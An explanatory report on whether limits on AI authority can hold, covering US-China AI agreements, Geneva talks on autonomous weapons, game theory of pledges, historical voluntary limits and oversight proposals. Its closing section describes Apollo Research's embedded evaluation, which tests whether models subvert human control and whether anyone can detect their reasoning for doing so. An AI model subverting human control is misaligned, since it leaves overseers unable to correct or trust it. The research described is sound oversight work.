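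Trump and Xi went on to discuss AI more broadly in 2026. At their Washington summit in September they agreed to hold regular talks on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House did not explain what kind of incident would be serious enough to use it. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

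The channel does not limit anyone's authority, but it could still be useful. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, China may be unable to tell whether it was an accident or an attack. A prompt call from the US government explaining that it was an accident could stop China from retaliating, but only if China believed it. China might not, because a government that had ordered the attack would also have good reason to call it an accident.

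The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship could support. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

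Trump ruled out any slowdown in AI development at the time, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and estimating its lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His remark concerned capability, and it does not contradict what his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced two months later, because a government could build AI as fast as possible and still insist that officers approve every attack.

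Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people must always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gave a third wording, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

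These are different limits. Suppose an officer orders 500 drones into a valley, where they choose and attack their own targets. A person launched the operation, so it satisfies the third version. It breaks the first, because nobody takes part in the decisions about whom to kill. Whether it satisfies the second depends on whether the attack counts as "major", which Bessent did not define.

The Chinese account is less specific. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. His proposal did not mention military decisions. He had said much the same in Washington in September.

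| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents | The same in substance |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI not autonomous in major military actions | AI should remain under human control; nothing specific to the military |

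The accounts are compatible, and Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. But neither government seems to have published a joint text, a definition of a major military action or any means of checking compliance. On the same day, the leaders published a declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that covered nuclear war, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials, but had no point on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

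American military planning shows no sign of having changed. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots to all the armed forces. Eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, the officials setting up the command told senior commanders in a memo that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). This does not breach the understanding Bessent described, because an uncrewed drone can still need an operator's permission to attack, and the memo was about building drones in large numbers. The understanding is so loose that it is hard to say what would breach it.

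Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and would survive the rivalry over AI. That is plausible for a decision such as starting a war, which leaders want to make themselves, but much less so for thousands of small decisions about targets, where the side that waits for human approval may lose the engagement.

### The talks in Geneva

During the same week, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, and its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

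States failed to begin negotiating an instrument. The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for a group of government experts to "elaborate" one by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The conference president explained, in remarks reported by Yeni Şafak, that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. They had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference.

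| Who | Position | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Five more years of work on a non-binding instrument | Existing law already applies; non-binding rules are quicker to adopt and update; autonomy can reduce harm to civilians |
| Russia | No mandate for a binding treaty | Existing law is enough |
| Israel | Against binding rules | Existing law is enough; autonomous weapons may be more accurate |
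| More than 95 states, by campaigners' count | A binding treaty | Users cannot always predict or limit the effects; nobody may be accountable for unlawful deaths |

The United States gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November, described in Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*. It also argued in the paper that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it. Russia and Israel had set out their reasons at earlier sessions.

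The law of war already covers autonomous weapons, since it requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapons they use. But it doesn't settle whether a person must approve each attack, which is the limit on authority that states disagree about. The claim that autonomy can protect civilians is empirical, and the United States has an interest in it as a leading developer. If it is correct, it counts against a ban on all autonomous weapons but not against a requirement to test them. Governments can adopt non-binding rules quickly, which is an advantage while the technology is changing fast, but they can also relax them quickly.

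Supporters of a treaty worry most about weapons whose users don't know exactly what they will hit, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under these rules, a missile defence system that shoots only at missiles could remain legal. According to Anews, the UN human rights office says that without a ban, armed groups and criminals could more easily get weapons that target people. This argument should appeal even to a military power, which would gain nothing if its enemies at home had such weapons.

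Russia led the opposition and delayed the talks from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*. Diplomats said Russia had not acted in good faith, whereas the Americans had sought a text everyone could accept. The American delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it would not commit to a binding treaty. The result was closer to the American position than to that of most other states.

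China and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine's position is notable because the country depends on drones in its war with Russia. China's position is weaker evidence of restraint. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, China limited the weapons of concern to those that cannot be stopped once started, which would exclude a drone with an off switch. China could also expect Russia and the United States to block a binding treaty, in which case it would give up nothing by supporting one. Reports disagree about France and Germany. Antena 3 lists both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, while Pravda.ru's *UN CCW Talks on Autonomous Weapons Stall Over Binding Treaty Opposition* puts them among those seeking binding rules.

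The consensus rule makes any strong agreement unlikely. Even if each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only 28%. In practice, the objections come from a few states with large investments in these weapons.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one without the United States, Russia and Israel. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations, and the Assembly does not need consensus. But a treaty without these three would leave some of the states most able to use autonomous weapons free to do so, and its members would have to consider whether they could safely restrain themselves against a neighbour that had stayed out. A treaty that included the three might hardly limit anyone. Neither option is obviously better, and the choice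 depends partly on whether a treaty among other states would make the three less willing to use such weapons.

### When does a pledge change what a state does?

Suppose two states face the payoffs of the first payment example, in which each gets 3 from mutual restraint and a lone defector gets 5. They now promise each other restraint. A state that breaks its promise is caught with probability *P* and then loses *r*, through damage to its reputation or the other state's response. Restraint is the best reply to restraint if

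3 ≥ 5 − *P* × *r*,

which means that *P* × *r* must be at least 2. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, a loss of 4 is enough to deter defection. If it is 5%, the loss has to be 40, eight times what the defector gains in total.

A vague promise lowers *P* even if inspectors can see everything, because they cannot prove a breach of an undefined limit. The Shenzhen understanding has this problem even before verification is considered. If the two governments agreed that "major" meant, for example, any attack on the other's territory, a breach would at least be recognisable. They could agree on a definition without letting inspectors examine any computers.

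Public statements can help in an assurance game, where each side wants to restrain itself if the other will. The Lima statement may have helped a little. After the American president publicly denied that the United States was automating nuclear launch, a Chinese general who suspected it had slightly less reason to do so. But the same statement would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that intended to defect would make it too.

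The Geneva mandate leaves states' incentives almost unchanged until at least 2028. It might even encourage some states that expect rules in two years to deploy autonomous weapons now, because negotiators find it easier to ban weapons that nobody yet relies on.

Directive 3000.09 works differently because the Pentagon can enforce it on its own staff. An official who wants to build an autonomous weapon that attacks people must get it through the senior reviews or obtain a waiver, both of which take time. This changes the official's incentives but not the government's, since the same department can rewrite the rule. The overdue update is therefore a good test of the Shenzhen understanding. The department could use it to require that a person approve any major operation, and to define "major". American officers would then have to obey the requirement, and China could compare their conduct with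 the text.

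## Which earlier voluntary limits held, and which broke?

Companies, scientists and governments limited themselves under competition long before AI agents existed. We compare six of those limits by what a defector gained, whether its rivals could see the defection, who could punish it, and what happened. Only the last, automated trading, concerns what machines may do unsupervised, but in all six an actor could gain by dropping a limit while others kept it.

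### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. No company could repair that reputation alone, so in October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it.

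The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. A company could satisfy the waste-reduction section by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled nobody by the late 1990s. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Expulsion was a mild threat anyway because, as Jennifer Nash points out, a firm can get many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying without belonging to it. A member that did nothing saved the cost of cleaner plants and still shared in the better reputation.

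King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code changed what members did. They used federal emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its reported emissions differed from the prediction.

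The 130 firms that belonged in 1990 were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than similar firms. Relative to their sectors, they improved more slowly than non-members over the next six years. After the code began, the yearly reduction in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by less than 2 among members.

These results are stronger evidence that the code did not help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, members' relative improvement was no longer significantly slower, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the code would have looked like a success without non-members for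 comparison.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found a worse result using data up to 2001 and a method designed to correct for which firms chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equivalent to more than three years of progress at the 4% annual decline across all the plants they studied. Membership does seem to have made accidents less common, although estimates of the effect vary more than fourfold with the statistical method. Self-interest could explain the difference, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from its emissions falls on other people.

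King and Lenox hoped that outside verification would rescue the programme. In 2002 the association told its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 it required every member to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

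This result is discouraging for anyone who expects audits alone to solve the problem. The most likely explanation is that a certifier checks what the code requires, and this code required procedures. An auditor could similarly certify that a payment firm has an approval rule, even if its employee signs whatever the agent proposes.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect one another. The sociologist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judges INPO a surprising success. His title refers to the danger the utilities shared, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them.

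INPO rated each plant after sending a team to examine it. Many team members were on loan from other utilities. At a closed annual meeting, INPO's president showed the utilities' chief executives how every company had scored. The industry's mutual insurer also took the ratings into account when setting premiums. A careless utility was therefore likely to face embarrassment in front of its peers and higher premiums long before it had an accident.

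INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. But the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could close a plant, and Rees called it a "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, after which the NRC did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

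At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the two kinds of pressure combined. The NRC ordered both reactors to shut on 31 March 1987, after repeatedly finding control room operators asleep (*The Nation*, Los Angeles Times, 1987). The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not at first acknowledge how deep its problems went. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, strongly criticised the company's management and its plan to reorganise, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The company produced a comprehensive plan in April, after what the NRC called considerable prodding from itself and other outside organisations. Pate's criticism may have mattered a great deal, but he made it while the NRC was keeping both reactors shut.

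Competition was also weak. Most utilities had local monopolies, and the states that set their prices usually let them charge customers for the cost of running a plant safely. A utility could therefore spend more on training without losing customers to one that spent less, but a payment firm that keeps its employee at the approval step might lose customers to one that does not.

Unlike Responsible Care, INPO can't be judged by comparing members with non-members, because every nuclear utility joined. The NRC was also tightening its own rules over the same years, which makes INPO's effect hard to isolate. INPO kept its inspection reports secret, which probably made plant staff more candid but prevented outsiders from judging the results. A watchdog group that obtained some of the reports found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor published, according to the Los Angeles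 Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. GAO found that the NRC had occasionally issued no public notice of a hazard because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses.

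No one is known to have broken the 1974 voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. It lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when most participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to resume the work with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and laboratories that broke the guidelines could lose federal funding.

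A defector could have gained a few months' lead on a discovery, which matters to a scientist's career. But getting credit would have required publishing, which would have revealed the breach to every colleague who had waited. Journals could refuse the paper, and funders could refuse the next grant. The researchers also had a selfish reason for caution, because they and their students would have been the first exposed to a dangerous bacterium.

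Restraint became harder once a more valuable result was within reach. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco was competing with a group at Harvard to copy the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. The team used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. It then destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public didn't learn of the violation until several months later. The team broke the guidelines, not the earlier moratorium, but the case suggests that the moratorium might have held less well if it had lasted for years.

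The NIH began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978, as experiments continued without the accidents people had feared. Biologists therefore did not have to follow a burdensome limit for long, and nobody knows whether they would have.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a test ban treaty. They had signed no agreement to stop and allowed no inspections. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume unless the Western powers did.

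France had not joined the moratorium on nuclear tests, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960. Because France was an American ally, its tests gave the Soviet Union an argument for resuming its own. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would start testing again. It exploded the first bomb on 1 September and more than 50 others by early November, including the largest ever tested, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size must have taken months to prepare.

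The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, but it had let its preparations for atmospheric testing lapse and did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after that explosion. In the terms used earlier, the time to discover the defection was close to zero, but the time to respond was long. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

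It was also unclear what the moratorium prohibited. While it was in force, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen experiments in which a small nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The American government did not count these as weapons tests, and they may have been harmless, but a Soviet general who learned of them could reasonably have disagreed.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lasted longer because it banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. The two sides could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty left out underground tests and both sides continued them.

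### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. A country that kept using them saved the cost of replacing them, while all countries shared the damage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cutting production and use. It also required them to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling CFCs to those countries or buying products containing CFCs from them.

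In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these trade restrictions changed countries' incentives. Without them, countries can face a prisoner's dilemma, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 101 countries, and joining costs a country 4 but gives each of the others a benefit of 0.2. If every country joins, each gains 20 from the others and pays 4, so all are better off by 16. But any one country would do better by staying out while the others joined, because it would get the 20 without paying the 4.

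Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and that each trading partner is worth 0.1. If *k* of the 100 others have joined, a country that stays out loses 0.1*k* in trade. A country that joins pays 4 and loses 0.1(100 − *k*) in trade with those outside. Joining is the better choice if

0.1*k* > 4 + 0.1(100 − *k*),

which means that *k* must be more than 70.

| Others already in the treaty | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
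|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | Stay out |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | Stay out |
| 70 | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | Join |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | Join |

The Montreal Protocol's trade terms turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but participation still had to get past 70. The Protocol therefore came into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it, so no country had to give up trade for a treaty that almost everyone else had ignored.

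Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to cut off trade was credible because the restrictions kept CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, which protected members' own industries. Such threats are often hard to believe because they also hurt the country that makes them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

Countries also had reasons to join the Montreal Protocol besides the threat of trade restrictions. The United States expected large health benefits even if it cut CFCs alone, so for some rich countries cutting them was close to the best choice whatever others did. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes that they could sell. From 1990 the treaty paid poorer countries' costs of switching, and China and India joined only after that. It is hard to say how many countries would have joined because of the trade threat alone.

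Some producers violated the ban on CFC-11. In 2018 atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of the chemical had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted. Detecting the breach took about five years and depended on air samples, because official reports did not show it.

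### Automated trading

On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital made unintended stock trades for 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what happened.

Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The program had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disabled the count. When 212 ordinary customer orders reached the server, it kept sending new orders for them. Knight made over 4 million trades, was left with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, and lost more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm,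 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Senior staff were supervising and saw a large position building up when the market opened. The firm's systems had also sent employees 97 emails mentioning the faulty program before trading began. But nobody had designed the emails as alarms, and the monitoring screen did not show the limits that the firm was exceeding. The staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

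The Knight account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop an order. At that morning's average rate of about $148 million a minute, the software would have passed the limit in less than a second. Even if someone had noticed the problem and shut the system down within five minutes, Knight would still have held positions of about $740 million. A human check that works for one payment every two minutes is too slow for trading at this speed, and only an automatic stop could have kept the firm within its limit.

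Brokers had a competitive reason to skip checks on customers' orders. Each check delays an order by a tiny fraction of a second, which mattered to some customers who traded very fast. A broker that insisted on checks risked losing these customers to one that did not. Before 2010, some brokers let them send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks.

The SEC ended that choice in November 2010 with a rule that requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to block orders that are clearly mistaken or exceed set financial limits. The rule was already in force when Knight made its loss in August 2012, though that loss is sometimes taken as the reason for it. Knight was breaking the rule, even though its staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data. It fixed that fault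 but did not consider whether other systems could fail in a similar way.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013). That is less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost it. Knight bore most of the loss itself, so its share of the harm, *s* in the earlier formula, was high, and self-interest should have been enough to make it careful. It had misjudged *p*, the chance of a disaster, because an unused old program looks harmless, but it probably was not reckless. Knight's trades also affected other investors by helping to move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%.

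American stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, except near the end of the day. Any firm could switch off its own trading software when prices fall sharply, but its rivals might then sell first. A halt that binds everyone removes that fear, much as a compulsory helmet rule did for Schelling's hockey players.

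### What the limits that lasted had in common

| Case | What did a defector gain? | Could rivals see it? | Who could punish it? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, from 1989 | Savings on cleaner plants, with a share of the better reputation | With difficulty, from public emissions data | The trade association, by expulsion | Members kept the code on paper but cut pollution no faster than others |
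| INPO, from 1979 | Savings on training and maintenance | Yes, through inspections and ratings | Other utilities, the insurer and the NRC | It held, and safety probably improved |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few months' lead on a discovery | Yes, once the work appeared in print | Colleagues, journals and funders | It held until agreed precautions replaced it |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | A head start in weapons design | Large explosions, yes; preparations, no | The other side, by testing too | The Soviet Union ended it after 34 months |
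| CFCs, from 1987 | Cheaper production | Eventually, from air samples | Members, by restricting trade | It held, with some secret breaches |
| Automated trading | Faster orders and lower costs | Hardly at all | The SEC, once it had a rule | Firms' own controls left gaps, and regulators imposed limits on all |

Competitors in these cases never gave up a large gain for many years because of a promise alone. The biologists faced no formal penalties, but they gave up little and waited only seven months. INPO and the Montreal Protocol lasted for decades, and members of both could expect to lose something they valued if they stopped cooperating. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly argues that effective industry codes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties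 check compliance.

Detecting a defection was not enough to preserve a limit. The world knew about the Soviet tests within days, but the moratorium still ended because the only punishment available was to resume testing too. Outside checks were not enough for the certified chemical companies either. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, judged how a plant ran, and somebody could act on what they found.

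We can't estimate how often voluntary limits succeed from six well-known cases, because people remember the dramatic successes and failures. A list like this would miss limits that nobody tested or that firms quietly dropped.

### Where the comparison with AI authority fails

Companies had little to gain by breaking the limits in any of the civilian cases. A chemical company that skipped its clean-up saved some money, and a utility that neglected training could not take over the national electricity market. Even the Soviet Union could not win the Cold War with one season of nuclear tests, because the United States kept enough weapons to retaliate. Nobody in these cases could expect to escape punishment by winning outright. If delegating more to AI ever offered a good chance of such a win, penalties like low INPO ratings and higher insurance premiums would not deter anyone, and the history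 of industry codes would be a poor guide to whether limits on AI would hold.

Most firms would also gain only modestly from dropping human approval, so the comparison is closer in their case. The greater difficulty is that a breach would be harder to detect. A nuclear explosion produces shock waves and fallout, CFCs stay in the air for decades, and a biologist has to publish to get the credit. A company that lets its AI agents act without approval can keep the whole gain without disclosing anything. Even Responsible Care was easier to check, because federal law required plants to report their emissions, but King and Lenox still needed ten years of data to show that the code had made no difference.

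Slow detection also matters more for limits on AI authority. Finding the illegal CFC-11 took five years, which was acceptable because the ozone layer changes over decades, but the defecting firm in the earlier example needed only 21 months to build a 50% lead.

Automated trading is the closest of the six to delegated AI authority, but it is easier to regulate than many AI agents. Every order has to pass through a broker to reach an exchange, so a regulator can require a check at that point, and the exchange keeps its own record of what arrived. Banks could provide the same check and record for an agent's payments, but nobody outside a company does so for an agent that directs the company's research. The limits on a trading program are also simple to state as a number of shares or dollars, while a rule that would stop an agent from choosing a bad experiment to run next is much harder to write.

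## Which proposals could make limits on AI authority hold?

In the payment example, each firm drops its approval rule because it gains more than it expects to lose. Proposals to prevent this change different parts of that calculation. Some reduce the danger of being the only one to keep a limit, and others make a breach easier to discover or increase what the violator loses. Several of the best-known proposals limit what companies or states may build but don't specify how much authority an AI system gets once it is built.

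| Proposal | What it changes | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| A contract that binds once enough rivals sign | The danger of restraining alone | Whatever the parties agree on |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | The chance that others notice a breach | Nothing by itself |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | The share of the harm the firm bears | Authority, by making delegation more expensive |
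| A legal duty to have a person approve | Whether a firm may delegate at all | Authority |
| A verified pause between states | What both sides may build | Development |
| Threatened sabotage | What a state risks by trying to dominate | Development |
| Demonstrated restraint | How much rivals fear a powerful state | The use of AI against other countries |

Two kinds of rival can undermine any of these. A hidden defector accepts the limit and secretly breaks it. A non-participant never accepts it.

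### Contracts that bind only if rivals sign

An assurance contract takes effect only once enough parties have signed it. Suppose firm A agrees to keep its employee at the approval step if firm B does the same. If B signs, each earns 3. If B refuses, the contract never takes effect, both remove their employees, and each earns 1, as they would have without a contract. So A loses nothing by signing, whereas an unconditional promise could leave it with 0.

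A larger group has to decide how many signatures to require. In the industry of twenty described earlier, a firm gains 2 by delegating, and each firm that delegates lowers every firm's payoff by 0.3. If all twenty delegate, each gets a payoff of −4. The table shows the results when the number of signatures exactly meets the threshold. The last column assumes that each firm independently has a 95% chance of signing.

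| Signatures required | Result for each signatory | Result for each outsider | Chance of enough signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | No outsiders | 36% |
| 18 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 92% |
| 12 | −2.4 | −0.4 | Almost 100% |

If the contract takes effect only when all twenty firms sign, no firm can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint, but any single firm can block it. A threshold of 18 removes that veto, but it also lets two firms stay out and do better than the signatories. Some firms would therefore wait for others to sign, so the true chance of success would be lower than 92%.

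A firm can also sign and then cheat. In the two-firm example, A gains 2 by cheating, so if B has a 10% chance of proving the breach, damages must be at least 20 to deter A. American courts often refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the actual loss, so the parties would probably also need better audits. But a court can still order a firm to pay after it has taken the whole market, when rivals can no longer retaliate.

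The contract does not bind companies that refuse to sign or are founded later. The signatories could include a clause that releases them once outsiders have 20% of the market, but then a single outsider that reached that share would end the limit for everyone.

Competitors who make such an agreement may also break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and two payment firms that agree to keep a slow approval step give up competing on speed. They may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Courts are usually more tolerant of technical safety standards, so a rule that a person must approve payments above $10,000 would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than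 an agreement to delay new products.

The government could remove much of this antitrust risk. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers of the most advanced models, describes four versions of an agreement to stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In the weakest, only public pressure makes a developer pause. In the second, developers agree to pause together under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses.

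The third version could require frequent pauses. If each of six developers had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, all six would have to pause in 47% of years. But each would also have a reason to help the others pass. The scheme limits development, but payment firms could adapt it by agreeing to restore human approval everywhere if one firm's agents caused a serious loss.

### Evaluators inside the companies

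In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by AI company employees.

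Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and that the accord includes independent evaluations. It also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

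Evaluators who only test a finished model shortly before release cannot tell how much authority its developer gives it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before release, and that many depend on the procedures and controls around a model. A company can change a model's permissions, for example, without changing the model itself.

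#### What the companies have done since

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware and office space, and can use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Two other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, a technology firm, is to work on model tests.

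OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

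| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team as colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff |
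| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI has so far done less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of employee-level access. It also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assessment at OpenAI will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote.

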